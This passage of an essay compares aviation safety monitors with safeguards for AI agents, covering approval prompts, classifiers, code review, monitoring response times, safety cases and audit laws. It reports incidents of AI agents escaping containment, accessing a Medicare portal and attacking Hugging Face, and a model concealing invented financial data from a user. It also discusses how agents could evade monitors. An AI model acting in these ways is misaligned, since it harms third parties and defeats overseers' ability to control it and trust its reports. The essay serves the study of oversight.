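The monitor needs accurate measurements of the aircraft's state. If its height measurement can be wrong by 50 metres, it has to act 50 metres earlier in the dive above, and too many such margins bring back the unwanted interventions. A faulty sensor can also make a monitor that is otherwise working correctly dangerous, as happened with MCAS. Hobbs and Li note that most aircraft carry three or four copies of important equipment and compare them by voting, and that Auto GCAS uses hardware and software checks before it requests a manoeuvre. They doubt that redundancy is the best remedy for AI itself, which can fail in unfamiliar ways. Several copies of one network, for example, would be open to common-cause failure, as would a monitor that gets its information about the world from the network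 it is checking.

The backup has to work from every state in which it takes over. Suppose a controller issues a dangerous command c times per flight hour and the monitor misses a fraction m of them. The monitor also takes over without cause f times per hour, and the backup fails in a fraction b of all takeovers. The crash rate is then about

c × m + (c + f) × b.

With a poor controller (c = 10⁻³), a very good monitor (m = 10⁻⁷), and f = 10⁻⁵, missed commands cause a crash only once in 10¹⁰ hours. But if the backup fails in 1 takeover in 100, the second term is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 10,000 times the ceiling for catastrophic conditions. To meet the ceiling, the backup may fail in only about one takeover in a million. Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate that low by flying takeovers, so the designer has to prove it by analysis, which is feasible only for a simple backup.

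Airliners have a weaker backup than the F-16 because they have to withstand only about 2.5 g in manoeuvres. In the same dive, a pull-up at that load would take about 545 metres instead of 210, so the monitor would have to act earlier and would interfere more often. For a learned system that lands an airliner, the natural backup is to climb away and try again, but jet engines can take several seconds to build up thrust, and another aircraft may be in the way. Hobbs and Li describe a related system, Auto ACAS, which steers fighters away from each other. If an aircraft has both this and a ground-avoidance system, engineers need to decide in advance what happens when the escape from the ground leads towards another aircraft.

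Finally, a monitor can enforce a limit only if someone can state it. Limits on height above the terrain or distance from another aircraft can be stated geometrically, but the requirement to recommend a sensible diversion airport cannot. A monitor could reject a runway that is too short or an airport beyond the available fuel, but it could not tell a poor choice from a good one. Many of the level 1 systems closest to approval produce information for a pilot rather than commands to the controls, so a monitor has little to block. Their safety still depends on how often crews catch a plausible error, which an applicant can find out only by testing crews. General-purpose AI agents pose the same difficulty on a larger scale, because people give them tasks for which nobody has written down the limits.

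## AI agents that rely on people to approve or stop their actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database. These tasks often have no exact limit that a run-time monitor could enforce, so developers use several partial safeguards, some of which depend on a person to notice a bad action. In 2026, developers and researchers published enough data to check how well people do this.

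### Which layers depend on a person

| Layer | What it does | What it needs from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Keep the agent away from certain files, networks or commands | Sensible settings in advance, but no reaction while the agent works |
| Automated monitor | Examines actions and blocks them or raises an alert | Nothing if it blocks the action itself; a quick response if it only raises an alert |
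| Approval prompt | Holds an action until the user answers | A correct judgement every time |
| Stop function | Ends the session or training run | Someone who notices the trouble in time |

If nobody responds, an agent that needs approval doesn't act, but one that only sends an alert usually carries on. The danger with an approval prompt is therefore a wrong answer. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints a ten-level scale of automation from 1978 that separates these cases. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. Stopping an agent can't restore data it has deleted or recall a file it has already sent.

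Shneiderman criticizes the scale for implying that more automation always means less human control. Permission limits support his criticism, because a user who gives an agent access to only one folder keeps firm control over the rest of the computer without answering any approval prompts.

Users can also loosen these limits. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, many of them broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.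 An assessor who gave credit for approval prompts would have been relying on a safeguard that many sessions lacked.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

These usage figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone does not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but they may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. To measure how well people review prompts, researchers need to test them with commands already known to be dangerous.

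Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when software asked for their permission to run it. The 1,053 participants, all paid professional testers, knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

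The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a company's live database. But people who know they are in a study often try harder than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default and reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Even so, the result would have to be wrong by a very large factor for approval prompts to look like a dependable safeguard.

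Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how often harm occurs overall.

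In August, Anthropic began making auto mode, in which the classifier replaces approval prompts, the default for most individual and team customers. Claude Code still goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. The user then has to take over a session that has already gone badly, possibly after an hour of doing something else, much like a driver who gets a takeover request.

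Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to think, but the experiment does not support relying on a prompt that appears among 50 routine ones. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to, but reviews each action when the work affects other teams.

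### Code review at three times the volume

A programmer who reviews finished code has more time than one who answers an approval prompt. The usual unit of review is the pull request, a proposed change that a colleague checks before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

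The company reached its goal in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
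| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers probably did not have time to read everything as carefully as before, though some may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

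The best argument against reading too much into these figures is that the quality measures did not get worse. The company merged about the same share of pull requests and later reverted no larger a share. AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes, so reviewers were not simply letting them through. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but their measures could miss security flaws, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They studied one company with unlimited AI budgets, and other companies may have adapted differently.

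Automated review may not solve the volume problem either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found that some developers had adopted AI reviewers because they could not keep up. Its statistical results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty. These results can't show cause and effect, since the people with the worst backlogs may be the most likely to try AI review.

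### How long detection and response took

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long a developer can take to learn what its agents have done. On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July.

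OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, models that review its reasoning and actions, and automated investigators that decide whether to alert a person.

| Case | Interval |
|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days until OpenAI learned of the access |
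| Hugging Face | 7 days from the end of the attack until OpenAI traced it to its agents |
| Replay of the Hugging Face activity with the new monitoring | About 30 minutes from the agents' escape to an alert, more than 30 hours before the breach |
| A separate training incident in September | An alert within 15 minutes; a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later |

The September incident is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI built the new monitoring after it knew what the Hugging Face attack looked like. But three minutes is only the time until someone began the review. A response time should also include the time it takes to diagnose the problem and end the danger.

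Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's target is for staff to have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activities it covers.

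Nuclear regulators would compare that hour with the time available. In the Hugging Face replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before the breach, so even a slow team would have had a large margin. But an agent can delete a database in seconds, and an alert half an hour later helps mainly with repairing the damage. Only a permission limit or a check before the action protects the data in such cases.

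The hour also starts only when monitoring detects a possible problem, as the three-second autopilot allowance starts only when the pilot notices the fault. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did not know of any problem for at least six weeks.

OpenAI has moved towards designs that pause the system before a person decides whether it should continue. In July, OpenAI described a monitor for long tasks that can pause a session and let the user decide whether to resume. In September, it proposed that a priority alert during training should page the person on call and automatically pause the affected run. If that person doesn't respond, the run stays paused. This automatic pause resembles a level 3 car's minimum-risk manoeuvre, and it requires much less proof that somebody will respond than a design that relies on a person to stop the run. The remaining risk is that a person wrongly decides to resume.

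### An invented agent

Suppose an agent attempts one harmful action a day. An automated monitor misses 10% of these, and human reviewers miss 20% of the rest that reach them. The number that get through is

1 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 per day,

or one every 50 days. If the reviewers approve whatever the monitor passes, it is

1 × 0.10 = 0.10 per day,

or one every 10 days. The same reviewers still appear on the organization chart, but they no longer prevent any harm.

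In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, which left the agent's user dependent on people to stop them. The testers refused only 6 of those 116 (about 5%), compared with about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. So the two safeguards tended to miss the same commands.

| Safeguards, for one dangerous command a day | One gets through every |
|---|---|
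| Classifier alone | 9.1 days |
| Classifier and testers, if their errors were independent | 10.5 days |
| Classifier and testers, with their measured overlap | 9.6 days |

Adding the human reviewers would therefore lengthen the interval by about half a day. The actual increase may be smaller, because the testers did not know that a classifier had passed the command, and reviewers who knew this would probably check less carefully because of automation bias.

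A permission limit can lengthen the interval much more. If it removes the access that nine in ten harmful actions need, the invented agent's interval rises from 10 days to 100 without any human review, provided the monitor misses the remaining actions at the same rate. However, the agent can no longer do legitimate work that needs the same access.

### Severity and common causes

An assessor should first classify the harm that would occur if nobody responded. For an agent, that harm depends mostly on its permissions. On the 0-to-10 scale Anthropic used for its own sessions, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The same model could do any of these with the right access. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent from killing processes, which would have destroyed the work of hundreds of processors.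 A company that relied on an approval prompt to prevent this would have to classify the failure by the lost work, even though a user could prevent it in seconds by clicking "no".

A monitor adds little if it shares the agent's weaknesses. Many monitors are language models, sometimes from the same developer, and may misinterpret an unusual command in the same way as the agent. A monitor or a person may also depend on the agent's account of what it did. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. A reviewer who reads only that model's summary has the same problem as a pilot whose instruments rely on a faulty sensor.

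The reviewer therefore needs a record that the agent does not write and can't change. OpenAI's September proposal includes tamper-proof transcripts and probes that monitor a model's internal activity as well as its text. Both help make the record more independent of the agent, but the probes still depend on the model they monitor, so developers have to check them again when the model changes.

### Model updates and the power to delay a launch

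AI models change more often than aircraft designs. GPT-6.1 Astra was due about a month after its predecessor and performed worse on honesty and on staying within its authorized scope, so a good result for one version does not carry over to the next. Changing a safeguard can also make it miss attacks it used to catch. After Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it. On examples Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

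At a minimum, the tests that support the safety assessment should be repeated after each model update. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under EU rules, to consider updating the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The second duty is more useful because several versions can appear within six months. It would be better if it also covered changes in how people use the agent, because a team that goes from one session per engineer to four has changed its human safeguard even if the model stays the same.

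OpenAI itself holds the power to delay its launches. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes reviews by company bodies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well. Boeing also paid its authorized representatives, but the FAA had delegated their authority and could revoke it.

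The companies also face pressure to release models before their rivals do. A clause in OpenAI's framework, quoted by AiNews, lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause has a practical rationale, since one careful company can't prevent a risk that another has already created, but it also lets the least careful competitor influence everyone's standards.

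OpenAI has nonetheless accepted delays. It says it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept many jobs involving its Astra models on hold until it had moved them to more secure systems. It then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions show that safety staff can sometimes prevail. The cancellation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, and a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. A harder test would be whether safety staff could prevail when they objected to a model that customers liked.

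In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that a later pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. It argues for shared standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Setting a common test of human reviewers would be a useful early task for that body, because companies could no longer gain time on competitors by skipping the test.

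### Safety cases and audit laws

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the safety case to older safety-critical industries and re-examine how AI developers have adapted it.

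OpenAI published its own proposal on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that it covers only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and excludes internal and public use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal combines measures to train, contain and monitor the model with rules for the people in charge:

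- Staff write down their dissent before a run begins.
- The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run.
- The company must be able to pause a run and return to an earlier version.
- Staff investigate incidents and publish what they learned.

The written dissents could have helped at Boeing, where colleagues dismissed an authorized representative's concern about faulty sensor data and the FAA never heard about it. But if dissent stays inside the company, acting on it is up to the same executives who want to finish the run. Zvi would also let the board and technical staff stop a run, and would count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. Counting attempts is good practice when assessing any monitor, because assessors need to know how often the agent challenges it.

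By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also says that these requirements slow its releases.

State laws address the lack of outside scrutiny more directly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the act, covers the company's released models and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern independent verification and the registration of AI auditors. Illinois has its own audit law, SB 315.

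An outside auditor can be more independent than a company's chief scientist, but if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its published framework, the company could pass while relying on reviewers who catch one dangerous command in seven. In a safety case, the developer at least has to state that it relies on reviewers, so a critic can ask for evidence that they catch dangerous commands. Audits and safety cases would work best together, with an auditor who can read the safety case and demand a trial of the reviewers.

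Type certification goes further than either, because the aircraft may not carry passengers until the regulator approves it. OpenAI does not want an equivalent for AI. Its proposed international standards are expressly not a system for licensing or approving models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reports that the company supports a federal framework similar to SB 315 that would override state laws on the same risks. A federal agency would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. That would avoid long delays for a technology that changes every month. It would also leave the final decision to the company that would lose from a delay.

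### Agents that work against a safeguard

The methods in aviation and nuclear power may not suit AI agents at all. Engineers can estimate an angle-of-attack sensor's failure rate from years of service, but an agent's rate of harmful actions changes with the task, the user's instructions and the model version. When OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour in September 2026, it said they did not indicate how often such behaviour occurs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

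Unlike a sensor, an AI agent can also hide its faults. One of OpenAI's reports describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. If an agent can act against a safeguard, multiplying the two failure rates, as in the invented example, is no longer valid, because a monitor that misses 10% of ordinary mistakes might miss nearly all the actions that an agent has disguised. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

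The best reply is that an assessor can keep the method without estimating how often the agent misbehaves. Nuclear regulators already do this when they assume a digital protection system fails and ask what else can do its job. For an agent, the assessor would assume that it attempts the worst action its permissions allow, that the monitor misses it and that nobody responds. If the result is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce the permissions or add a safeguard the agent can't influence.

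Tests can also use deliberate attacks instead of average cases. Apollo's examples were more malicious than anything Anthropic expected from its own model, and after the improvements the classifier missed 7% of them. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate in real use, but it is more relevant to an agent that works against its monitor than a rate based on ordinary mistakes. Researchers can measure how well human reviewers perform, whatever the agent does, by planting dangerous commands themselves.

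This reply works well when an agent can do its job with narrow permissions, but less well for an agent that maintains a company's live systems, which needs the access that could do the most damage. The limits can also fail. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models, and it now has its strongest models try to break out of their own containment. For agents with broad access, a developer may be unable to show that the worst case is tolerable, and could then justify the agent only by relying on safeguards with unknown failure rates.
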